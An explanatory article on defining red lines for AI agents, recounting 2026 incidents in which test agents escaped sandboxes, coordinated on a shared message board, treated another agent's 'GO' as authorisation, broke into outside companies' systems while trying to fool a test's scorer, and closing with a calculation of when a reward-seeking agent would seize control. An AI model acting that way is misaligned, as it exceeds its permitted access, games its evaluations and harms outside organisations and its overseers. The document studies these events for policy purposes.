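# Red lines for agentic AI and how they could be defined and enforced

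## AI agents and the events of 2026 that led to calls for a limit

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code runner or an account, without a person approving each step. Developers test new agents before release, partly to find out how much damage they could do. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that agents under such tests had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. None of the four companies had intended its agents to interact with those organisations. The disclosures contributed to a political argument over whether some conduct by agents should be banned altogether.

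### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, the model only produces text, so a developer wraps it in a second, fairly ordinary program, often called a harness, that runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a next step, such as running a search, opening a file or executing code. The harness carries out that step, adds the result to the record and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is finished or the budget runs out. The record serves as the agent's memory, but it can outgrow what the model can take in at once, so on long jobs the agent may also keep notes in files.

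A user who asks a chatbot for three days in Lisbon in May for under 600 euros gets a few paragraphs suggesting flights and a hotel or two, and then has to book the trip. An agent with a browser and a card number can do the booking itself. It looks up flights, finds that the cheap one leaves at five in the morning, tries the day before, sees that the hotel costs more that night, goes back to the first date, pays, and checks the confirmation email. Neither the user nor the developer planned this sequence, because each step depended on the result of the last. This makes agents useful but also hard to restrict, since a rule against one step does not rule out the alternative that the agent tries next.

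Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python packages. To create a PyPI account, Claude needed an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free phone number service or get money to pay for one, despite trying several ways, so it went back and found an email provider that would let it register. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that had no part in the exercise, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and for most of the run the model's reasoning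 treated the registry as part of a simulation.

### Capability, propensity, permissions and autonomy

Calling an agent "dangerous" may mean any of four things, and a law or company rule could address each one separately.

Capability is what a system can do when it has the means and tries. Developers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. ExploitGym, for example, is a benchmark of 898 tasks in breaking into software. Before July 2026, it included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Such a score measures only skill, not what the system does when nobody has asked it to break into anything.

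Propensity is how often a system does something unasked when it is able to. In Anthropic's exercises, three Claude models each saw signs that they were dealing with real systems rather than a simulation. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 concluded that the systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion early but then reasoned itself out of it. A newer research model reached it late, after compromising a company's application, and stopped. All three were able to break in, but they responded differently to the signs that the systems were real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so the apparent improvement from older to newer model could be an accident of the particular cases.

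Permissions are the accounts, tools, money and network access that people have given a system. The card number in the Lisbon example is a permission, and so is an internet connection. Anthropic believed that its test machines had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests with it, had left one open. An agent may therefore have more access than anyone decided to grant. A capable agent can also widen its own access. OpenAI's agents had no open internet connection, but they obtained one through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI ran.

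Autonomy is how far a system acts without a human deciding or approving what it does. Suppose two people book the Lisbon trip with the same model and the same card. One has the agent show the itinerary and wait for a click before it pays, while the other lets it pay without asking. The model's skill, habits and access to money are the same in both cases, but the second agent has more autonomy.

### The Hugging Face incident

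In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed account, and Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an independent research firm. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment from the company.

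Their account has limits that affect how far it can be relied on. OpenAI set the period under study, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so the three investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

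On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a given target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves success. Under the instructions, any other route would count as failure. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer, without access to the open internet. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

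Many of the tasks had no solution, as the benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on such tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and on the evening of 8 July one of them set up a message board inside a software store that the sandboxes shared. Agents in training runs had been leaving each other messages there since May, but OpenAI's engineers had cleared that earlier board a few days before, as a side effect of rebuilding the store after an outage. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the new board and written over a thousand messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

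On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the open internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent obtained private files from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of other agents abandoned their own work to join in. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that were active on the board after the attack gained momentum.

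According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then some agents had turned back to OpenAI's own networks, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

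No human approved any of these steps, but in at least one case an agent acted as if someone had. It had stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, on the grounds that the task did not cover harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives a log of more than 17,000 events and reports no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day.

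The agents' motive took longer to establish. Investigators infer an agent's motive from the reasoning it writes out before acting. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", attributing the attack to a search for the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task, so they had little need for an answer key. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would contain clues about how to fool the scorer.

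The figures behind this are rough. Among 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or the records of earlier runs, with many showing both. When the agents were sorted by main motive, around 60% fell under the scorer and roughly 30% under solutions and records. An AI did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely. OpenAI's August account names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, so the two reports differ somewhat in emphasis. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and broke into an unrelated company in the process.

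The agents also misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, and many agents had the correct flag for days while the attack continued, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

Ignorance of the rules explains little of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues examined a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts on this point and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few agents withdrew when they saw what the others were doing. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. Such concerns very rarely changed the agents' behavior. The questions that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

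OpenAI had run the test without several of the protections that surround its public products because it wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs in ChatGPT's harness with ChatGPT's standing instructions. The company was measuring its own product, but if the result holds up, a model's propensity to attack depends heavily on the software and instructions around it, and a test of the model's skill would miss most of the difference. Even a hundredth of the original rate may be too high when tens of thousands of agents run at once.

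### The other breaches and the calls that followed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company (The Straits Times, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. The model stopped once it recognised the systems as real, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. All of these cases arose in tests involving Irregular, over internet connections that had been left open unintentionally. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had seen no need to announce its case because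 it considered that its safety checks had worked as intended.

Bills and calls for a slowdown followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one such call, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Press reports in September said that Barack Obama, the former US president, had also called for red lines on autonomous, self-improving agents. A red line is a limit that nobody may ever cross. It consists of a forbidden condition, a test for that condition and a consequence fixed in advance.

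## What Barack Obama said, and whether AI's benefits require agents

Barack Obama, who has held no office since 2017, argued at Colgate University in September 2026 that society can have the great benefits of AI without letting agents loose on the internet. If he is right, a red line for agents would sacrifice few of those benefits. Otherwise, the line would mean slower research and worse software, and its supporters would have to show that the added safety justifies those losses.

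### The remarks in order

Obama's earliest remarks are probably from two conversations with participants in his foundation's leadership programmes. The Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead* is undated, but one participant, Jenny Romano, was in the 2025–2026 European programme. In the first conversation, Obama predicted that AI would be more disruptive than social media and asked for a public regulatory structure because private companies control the technology. A week later, he told Romano that he had not yet seen an effective one. He suggested that people working on AI unite around a short list of issues: job displacement, safeguards for AI agents, and watermarks to distinguish real content from fabrications. The foundation's account does not specify any safeguards for agents.

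On 10 September 2026 Obama spoke at a private fundraising event with Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives. He said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could become dangerous, according to Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026), which relays a New York Times report based on a partial transcript from his office. He urged Jeffries to draw up a framework for a public conversation if the Democrats won the House in November, and he wanted the 2028 presidential candidates to make AI a central issue. Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) adds that he wanted the party to have plans for safety, for children and for people who lose their jobs. The Czech technology site SMARTmania pointed out in *Obama chce po demokratech plán na AI* that he named no regulatory mechanism.

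Four days later, after Amodei, Altman and Musk had publicly supported a slower pace, Obama posted a statement on X. Gil (2026) reported in *Barack Obama* that he called the companies' agreement a "good and necessary first step" and described himself as neither an accelerationist nor a doomer. He also asked Washington for concrete laws on safety, jobs and children. NDTV Profit's *Obama Says AI Is Moving 'At Lightning Speed'* gives a longer text of the post, including his view that AI is moving too fast for its own engineers to keep up.

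Obama made his fullest argument about agents on 18 September, in a public discussion at Colgate University in Hamilton, New York, which Mint and other outlets covered.

In late September, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported that Obama wants red lines to limit the development of language-model agents that are truly autonomous and improve themselves (*Obama chce "czerwonych linii". Trump nie będzie "w żaden sposób hamować"*). The report is in Polish and gives no occasion or source for the remark, so his original wording is uncertain. As president, he used the same phrase about chemical weapons in Syria.

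A red line has a forbidden condition, a test and a consequence, and this wording supplies only a rough version of the first. "Truly autonomous" might cover any agent that acts without approval of each step, such as one that pays for a trip to Lisbon without asking, or it might mean only an agent that nobody can stop. "Self-improving" is just as hard to define. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Jackson), the Institute for Security and Technology's director for AI security research asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. Using an agent to repair the training code for the next model is near the boundary between the two, and Obama didn't indicate which side it falls on.

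It is also unclear whether a system would have to be both autonomous and self-improving to cross the line. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not trying to build better versions of themselves, so a line that required both properties would not have covered them.

### The argument at Colgate

Obama accepted that AI could transform cancer treatment and speed up clean energy, according to Business Today, but he denied that either requires companies to release autonomous agents to the public. He told the audience that companies release them because "you have to market a product that people will pay money for", and because they have to justify their valuations. He thought their commercial position pulls them away from what society needs, but he did not accuse them of bad intentions.

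Obama said that competition and the fear of lawsuits will not correct this, just as they would not be enough to keep aircraft, medicines or food safe, so the federal government has to regulate. He considered state laws too local for software that operates everywhere. He thought federal regulation might take a couple of years or more, and he saw voluntary restraint by the companies as the only stopgap until then.

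His claim about valuations is difficult to test because it concerns motives. Companies profit from selling agents, but people may buy one because it saves them an evening of comparing flights, and a high share price doesn't show that the product is useless. The bigger difficulty is that the worst incident so far, the Hugging Face attack, did not involve an ordinary commercial product. Nearly all the agents in it ran on an unreleased research model, so a ban on releasing agents to the public would not have prevented OpenAI's test. The Polish wording covers the development of agents, so it would reach further than the Colgate argument.

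Obama also warned that a poorly instructed agent might pursue its objective in ways its controllers never intended. That happens, but clearer instructions might not have done much to prevent the July attack, since many of the agents involved knew they were going beyond their task.

### Does research need agents?

Well before today's language models existed, people were arguing about whether AI could remain just an instrument. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI might work as a "tool". One of his examples was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user.

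Some of the best-known results of AI in science fit this description. When a scientist enters a protein's chemical sequence, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape. The program has no accounts or browser, and it doesn't pursue a goal over many steps. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Jonathan Stokes and colleagues used AI in a similar way in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020). They trained a model on 2,335 molecules they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*, then used it to rank thousands of others. One high-ranking candidate, which they named halicin, worked against infections in mice. The researchers chose the question, did the laboratory work and decided what to try next.

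AlphaFold and the antibiotic model each do one job. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argue that a general system could also work without agency. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. One part, a world model, would generate theories that could explain the available data and estimate how probable each one is. The other would answer questions using all the plausible theories, weighted by their probability, so that its answer would itself be a probability. Asked whether a compound will shrink a certain kind of tumour, it might return 0.3, which would show a degree of doubt that a confidently worded paragraph could hide. The developers would train it to explain observations, whereas today's chatbots learn largely by imitating people and earning their approval.

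Such a system could also help choose experiments. A researcher could ask which experiment would best distinguish between two competing theories, and then run it. Bengio and his co-authors also want to use the Scientist AI as a guard on agents that other people build. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit.

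In 2025 Scientist AI was a research plan, so it makes Obama's claim plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. The plan also has a weakness, because anyone who has a very good question-answering system can turn it into an agent by putting it in a harness, repeatedly asking it which step would best achieve some goal, and executing the answers. A Scientist AI would therefore stay a tool only if nobody with access to it did this.

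The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen attacked the whole idea in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that a business that lets an AI system act for itself will beat one that does not, because a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, which is slow and adds human error. He also argued that learning well depends on many small decisions, such as which data to look at next, which experiment to run, how long to think about a problem and when to consult a database. In his view, a system that can make those decisions and learn from the results should end up better even at pure prediction than one that takes whatever data people give it.

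A 2024 experiment gives a sense of how large the effect can be. In *SWE-agent*, John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 2,294 problems from real software projects. The model solved 1.3% of them when it received some relevant files and had to write its repair in one go. It solved 12.5% when it could open and edit files, run the code and look at the errors. Today's models do far better than either figure, but because both tests used the same model, the roughly ninefold difference came from the ability to act and see the result.

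Something similar holds in at least some areas of mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has language models propose changes to a computer program. It runs and automatically scores each version, then feeds the best ones back to the models. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method known until then dated from 1969 and needed 49.

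So Gwern seems to be right that agency makes systems better at some kinds of research, and a red line against all agents would give up real benefits. But Obama objected more narrowly to agents acting in the public square, and AlphaEvolve needs no email account, credit card or open internet connection to test a program. The programmers' agent needed a copy of the project's files and a machine to run them on. Much of the gain comes from repeatedly trying something and checking the result, and for code and mathematics this can happen inside a closed system. Medical research is harder to close off because the checking happens in laboratories and clinics, but people there can stand between the system and the experiment, though this slows the work.

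There are two reasons for caution about this middle position. The first is that closed systems leak, as OpenAI's sandboxes did. A rule that permits research agents as long as they stay off the internet works only if the system stays closed, and the agents most useful for research may also be the most able to break out.

The other is that medicine and energy are favourable examples. A travel agent, an assistant that answers email or a program that reconciles a firm's invoices cannot do its job without reaching outside systems. Obama may think these uses worth giving up or delaying, but he did not make that case, which the people who pay for agents would want to hear. Gwern's economic point also applies here, since a company that holds back may lose its customers to one that doesn't, even if society could do without such agents. That supports Obama's conclusion that voluntary restraint will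 not last. It also means that a rule would have to bind all the competitors at once.

### Would markets and lawsuits be enough?

According to OK! Magazine's *Barack Obama Bashes Donald Trump and His Administration* (2026), Obama said that "one of Donald Trump's main advisers" believes companies will solve the safety problem because people would otherwise sue them. Obama rejected this view without naming the adviser. Business Today identifies the adviser as David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar and now helps to lead the president's council of science and technology advisers. In May, Sacks persuaded Trump to drop a planned executive order that would have subjected AI models to an extended government review, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*.

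In a post on X on 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman that they should slow down if their unreleased models are frightening, and that they need nobody's permission because their companies lead the field. He thought they had selfish reasons to slow down: "You face massive product-liability exposure if your products enable a truly damaging cyberattack." He added that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably, and that after the Hugging Face attack it was good business to trade some power for reliability. He suspected that the companies wanted an approval process because it would replace product liability and burden their rivals. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* he was blunter: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." Obama's paraphrase was roughly fair, although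 it left out Sacks's suspicion about the approval process.

Liability has supporters well outside Sacks's camp. Toyo Keizai's *深刻さを増すハッキング…AIの暴走で急浮上するオープンAIやアンソロピックの"法的責任* lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and has written that existing law does not exempt AI. Senator Josh Hawley made an early case for liability at a Senate hearing in 2023. He argued that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them, whereas a broad right to sue would let anyone harmed bring evidence to court.

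American law may also be especially well suited to holding AI companies liable. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) explains that product liability depends heavily on whether the maker could foresee the danger, and punitive damages on whether it knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. Few industries have warned about their own products as loudly as this one, and a plaintiff's lawyer could read those warnings to a jury. The companies would probably answer that the warnings show care. VandeHei and Allen also expect company lawyers to press for less candour. That would be bad for safety, because much of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies' own disclosures.

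The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits work better than regulation when companies know more about the risks than a regulator could, and when regulating every company would cost more than trying the occasional case. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it has a good chance of never being sued.

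AI companies know more about their systems than a government inspector would, which is a reason to prefer liability to inspection. Sacks conceded to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab", and an inspector would start with the same disadvantage. It is harder to judge which approach would cost less to administer, though there are only a few frontier companies to inspect.

The other two considerations favour Obama. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm exceeds its assets. The catastrophes that Amodei and others describe would far exceed a company's assets, and in the worst case no plaintiff would survive to sue. A company can also escape suit if the victim cannot tell whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face could not at first tell whose agents had attacked it, and Google's case stayed out of public view for months.

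Lawsuits also come late. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, told Hawley at the 2023 hearing that litigation can take a decade or more, and he reprints the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026). According to Toyo Keizai, courts have barely begun to rule on AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. Lawyers in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (Kang, 2026) are sceptical that anyone could go to court before the damage is done. Courts also base compensation on actual damage, so an award for what the July agents did to Hugging Face would be small compared with the harm they could have done.

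Product liability also usually applies only to products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI's research model was not one of them. Hugging Face could presumably sue for negligence instead, but it would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December. Claimants will then have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. However, the new rules compensate individuals, so they would be of little use to a company whose servers an agent had broken into. The EU also regulates AI directly through its AI Act, although Constantin presents Europe as having made Sacks's choice.

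Marcus recommends that combination. He argues that aviation has both liability and regulation, and that nobody would suggest airlines need only one of them. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who lists what governments require of cars, aircraft, drugs and finance: standards, verification, and incident reporting and investigation, as well as liability. Marcus adds that Hawley now supports regulation as well as lawsuits.

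Sacks's worry that approval might displace liability has some basis in the industries Obama cited. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device before sale barred an injured patient from suing under state law over its design. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court allowed a suit over a drug's warnings even though the federal regulator had approved the label. Whether approval shields a company from lawsuits therefore depends on how legislators write the statute. Sacks's worry is a reason to write the statute carefully, but only a weak reason not to have one.

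The comparison with aircraft and medicines also fits agents less well because a regulator examines a particular aircraft or drug for a stated use. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on the software, instructions and permissions that surround the model, so a regulator that approved a model would still know rather little about the agents that customers later build with it.

Airlines, drugs and food are precedents for conditional permission, not for a red line. Governments let airlines fly once they have met certain standards, and they let companies sell most drugs that pass their trials. The Colgate argument, if it succeeds, supports that kind of regulation. A limit that nobody may cross on any terms needs a further reason, for example that the harm would be irreversible or that no safeguard could be trusted to contain it.

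## What makes a limit a red line, and which lines have been proposed

A company that crosses a red line can't fix the problem by adding a safeguard, as an airline or a drug company often can. Whoever sets the line therefore has to define it precisely.

### The three parts

Suppose a law forbids any AI agent to put a working copy of itself on a computer that its operator does not control. The test for this forbidden condition could be whether an inspector finds such a copy running, whatever the operator intended. The consequence could be that the operator must shut the model down everywhere within a day and not restart it. Without the test, the operator can argue for months about whether a few copied files amount to a working copy. If the law did not also set the consequence, the government would have to negotiate one after a violation with a company that has every reason to ask for leniency.

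People also use "red line" for weaker limits than this, such as capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer must take extra precautions. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society launched in September 2025, quote the hacking threshold in OpenAI's safety framework as an example. Above a "critical" level of hacking skill, OpenAI must halt further development, but it can resume once it has specified adequate safeguards.

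A licence condition makes an activity illegal until someone shows that they meet a standard. With a voluntary pledge, the company itself judges whether it has kept its promise. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, leading companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the pledge includes no penalty for changing them.

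The Global Call's organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous "to permit under any circumstances". They want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, auditable ways to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. They leave penalties to national governments.

### Why some lines hold better than others

In *AI Red Lines*, a 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several co-authors set out criteria for a usable red line. It should describe a behaviour clearly enough to measure it. Ordinary people should find crossing it obviously unacceptable, and it should apply in every country and setting.

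In July 2023, Russell proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a system should be switched off if it breaks into other computers or copies itself. The ban on break-ins fits his later criteria well, since most countries already punish people for breaking into computers, and a company would struggle to justify an exemption to voters. The ban would also have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The phrase "truly autonomous", from the Polish report of Obama's remarks, is too vague to measure.

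The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) why conspicuous limits hold better than gradual ones. His main example was poison gas, which neither side used on the battlefield in Europe in the Second World War, even though both had it. They had no way to negotiate detailed rules during the war, so each had to guess where the other would stop. "No gas" could be understood in only one way, but "some gas" could have meant gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and neither side could count on the other to pick the same version.

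The same simplicity helps once a limit exists. If the limit is no gas at all, everyone can see that a single gas shell breaks it. An army that accepts a little gas has no obvious next place to stop, so its enemy will expect it to accept more. Schelling thought the same about nuclear weapons. A small nuclear bomb might do less damage than a large conventional raid but would still break the most visible limit in warfare.

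By Schelling's reasoning, a limit on the computing power used to train a model is fragile, because nothing distinguishes a model just above the limit from one just below it. A ban on agents copying themselves to outside machines is closer to Schelling's rule of "no gas". A ban on self-improvement is harder to place, because AI already helps with so much ordinary programming. Schelling's argument also assumes that both sides can see a violation. A gas attack is hard to hide, but an agent can copy itself to a rented server unnoticed.

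### Obama's line in Syria

Obama's best-known red line lacked most of these features. When a reporter asked him about Syria's chemical weapons on 20 August 2012, he said the red line for the United States would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would change his "calculus".

He counted moving the weapons as well as using them, but did not give a quantity. He also did not say who would decide whether Syria had crossed the line or how much proof they would need. He spoke of "enormous consequences", but a changed calculus could have meant anything from sanctions to an invasion.

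These gaps soon mattered. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that US intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. Obama wanted firmer evidence. In June his administration concluded that such attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and it promised the Syrian opposition more military support. On 21 August, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. The US government estimated that 1,429 people died, while French and British estimates were much lower.

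Obama prepared a missile strike but then decided to ask Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by giving up its chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea, and within a week Russia and the United States had agreed on a plan. The United States never carried out the strike. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014.

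Obama's defenders consider this a better result than the strikes he had threatened would have achieved. Missiles could have punished the Syrian government, but bombing the stores might have spread the chemicals, and much of the stockpile would have survived. Syria gave up its declared chemicals because it feared an attack, so the red line had some effect. Obama told Jeffrey Goldberg in *The Obama Doctrine* (2016) that he was very proud of the moment he held back.

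Barack Obama's former defence secretary, Leon Panetta, told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that a president who draws a red line puts his country's credibility at stake. Syria's chemical disarmament was incomplete. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. Syrian forces also repeatedly used chlorine, which is easier to obtain than sarin because industry needs it.

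The removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals was an achievement, but it came from a bargain nobody had planned in 2012. Obama had to choose the consequence after the line had been crossed, while legislators argued over whether there should be one at all. The convention Syria joined was much closer to a proper red line because it had a defined prohibition and professional inspectors, though they did not find everything.

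### Five proposals for AI

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* in *Science*. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* in February 2025. The Global Call followed in September 2025, and in October the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

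| Proposal | What it would forbid | What it targets | Does it name a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing, March 2024 | AI that copies or improves itself without human approval and help, seeks undue power, helps build weapons of mass destruction, carries out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or misleads its makers or regulators about any of these | Behaviour, and in places the mere ability | Only kinds of evidence, with no pass mark |
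| Cohen and colleagues, April 2024 | Building highly capable agents that plan over long periods | Development | Yes, indirectly: the resources needed to build one |
| Mitchell and colleagues, February 2025 | Building agents that can write and run their own code without limits set by people | Development | A description of the design, with no measurement |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Nothing specific yet; its examples include self-replication and systems that nobody can shut down | Uses and behaviour, with some examples about development | No, but it asks for verifiable lines |
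| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Development | No |

None of the five sets out a schedule of penalties, so none is a complete red line. Most also say little about the test. The Beijing scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line. IDAIS mentions rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do this. Nobody can yet prove this about a large language model, so a strict reading of the requirement would stop much current development. On a looser reading, a company could pass by showing that its system behaved well in a set of trials.

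The Beijing text also mixes limits on behaviour with limits on capability. It forbids AI systems to take actions that unduly increase their power, which is a limit on behaviour, but it forbids them to be able to carry out certain cyberattacks, which is a limit on capability. The organisers of the Global Call blur the two as well, since they describe AI behaviours as "what the AI systems can do". A system that can copy itself but never does would break a ban on the capability but not a ban on the behaviour.

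Leaving the lines open helped the Global Call attract support. It now has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, who did not have to agree on any particular prohibition. Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he signed despite doubts about the word "soon" and about how the text describes current models. Because the lines are open, however, governments still have to do all the difficult drafting.

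Mitchell and colleagues base their case on autonomy, arguing that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The *Statement on Superintelligence* would ban superintelligence, which does not yet exist, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since taken up the idea in Congress. Its signatories want the ban to stay until there is strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe and controllable. Because developers could eventually satisfy those conditions, the proposal is closer to a moratorium than to a permanent prohibition. A newer declaration on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats those conditions and adds an unconditional ban on designing AI to self-replicate, autonomously self-improve or resist shutdown.

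### The argument for a ban on agents that nobody can test

Cohen and colleagues give a reason why conditional permission would not be enough for long-term planning agents, which choose among plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long period. They worry most about agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward for good results and is adjusted to earn more.

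Suppose such an agent is very capable and tries to collect as much reward as possible over many years. The people who supply the reward might reduce it or switch the agent off. The agent could remove that risk by taking control of the reward and keeping people from interfering. The danger would come from its skill at pursuing its goal, even if it had no hostility towards people.

Their argument is verbal, but a simple calculation shows why the long planning period matters. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a day and faces a 1% chance each day that its operators will permanently shut it down. If it plans over 10,000 days, it can expect about 100 units from obeying. Seizing control would give it 10,000 units if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so the attempt has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of success is above about 1%. An agent that plans over only ten days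 can expect about 9.6 units from obeying and at most 10 from seizing control, so its chance of success would have to be above about 96%.

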